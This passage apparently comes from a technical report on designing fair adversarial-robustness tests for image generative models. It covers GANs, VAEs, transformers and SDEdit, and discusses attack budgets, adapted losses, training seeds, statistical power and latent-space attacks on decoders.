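| Same data and task | All models train on the same portraits and enlarge the same unseen ones | Models, without differences in what they learned or have to do |
| Same attacked input | Pixels of the small portrait, with ε in steps of 1/255 | Damage when every attacker has the same freedom |
| Comparable size | Similar parameter counts, repeated at a second size | The effect of the family and the effect of size |
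| Adapted attacks | Several losses per model, keeping the most damaging result for each portrait | Each model at the weakest point found |
| More steps and restarts | Increase both until the damage levels off | Models, without differences in how far the search got |
| Averaging over random draws | Increase the number of draws until the damage levels off | Models that sample and models that do not |
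| Several budgets | For example 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16/255 | Entire damage curves, including any crossings |
| Clean and random-noise baselines | Score both for every model | Damage due to the attack's direction and damage due to any disturbance |
| Several training seeds | Train each model from different random starting weights | Families, and not single sets of weights |

A fair test adapts the attack to each model's known obstacles. Attacking the transformer requires a loss on the features before rounding, or a straight-through estimate of the gradient. The VAE should face both a latent attack and an output attack, since either can fail alone, and a method such as GRILL if gradients vanish. The experimenter should also use the same losses on the GAN wherever they apply. Each search should run until it levels off, because giving every model the same number of steps favours the model that is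 slowest to attack. The experimenter should also report computing time, since a model that takes a hundred times longer to attack has some practical advantage.

Models that sample need one more correction, because two runs on the same clean input already give different outputs. For SDEdit, the test would measure damage from a baseline of about 0.85 instead of 1. The test should also include the same VAE with its random sampling turned off.

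Training seeds matter more than the number of photographs. Suppose that GANs and VAEs truly differ by 0.05 in MS-SSIM, and that the score varies between training runs of the same model with a standard deviation of 0.04. With n runs of each, the standard error of the difference is 0.04 · √(2/n):

| Training runs of each model | Standard error | True difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.9 |
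| 5 | 0.025 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 2.8 |

Testing on more photographs does not reduce this error. Bychkov and colleagues ran careful significance tests across photographs. Such tests can show that one set of weights is more robust than another, but not that the result would hold after retraining.

Such a test can rank complete systems, but it cannot show which of their many differences is responsible. Identifying the cause requires pairs of models that differ in only one respect. Choi and colleagues include one such pair, ESRGAN and RRDB, and the codecs with and without self-attention are another. An experimenter could also train the same encoder and decoder three times, once with an ordinary reconstruction loss, once with a discriminator, and once with a VAE's loss and random sampling.

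The full programme would take a lot of computing time. Bychkov and colleagues used about 25,000 GPU-hours, because trying every attack and loss on every codec variant produces more than 1,400 attacked images from each photograph. A smaller study could use fewer photographs and keep the seeds.

### Why an unconditional GAN needs a separate test

An unconditional GAN takes no source image, so it cannot be included in the portrait test. An attacker changes its latent vector instead, and the size of that change is not measured in pixel values, so the results cannot be plotted on the same damage curve as those of pixel attacks.

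The natural counterpart to a GAN's generator is a VAE's decoder. For a fair comparison, both should have the same number of latent entries and train on the same data. If the attack limits the change to each entry, a vector of 512 entries can move √8, or about 2.8, times as far as one of 64. The experimenter should therefore fix the total distance instead, and keep every attacked vector plausible as a draw from the prior.

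The measure of damage should also include a second score for whether the new image is still a convincing face, because a changed face is not in itself a failure.

The result would apply only to the decoders. The same models can rank differently under latent attacks and pixel attacks, so the ranking might not hold in the portrait test. A transformer that generates an image token by token has no equivalent latent vector, so the closest test for it is the one suggested for translation, which forces one wrong token into the output.
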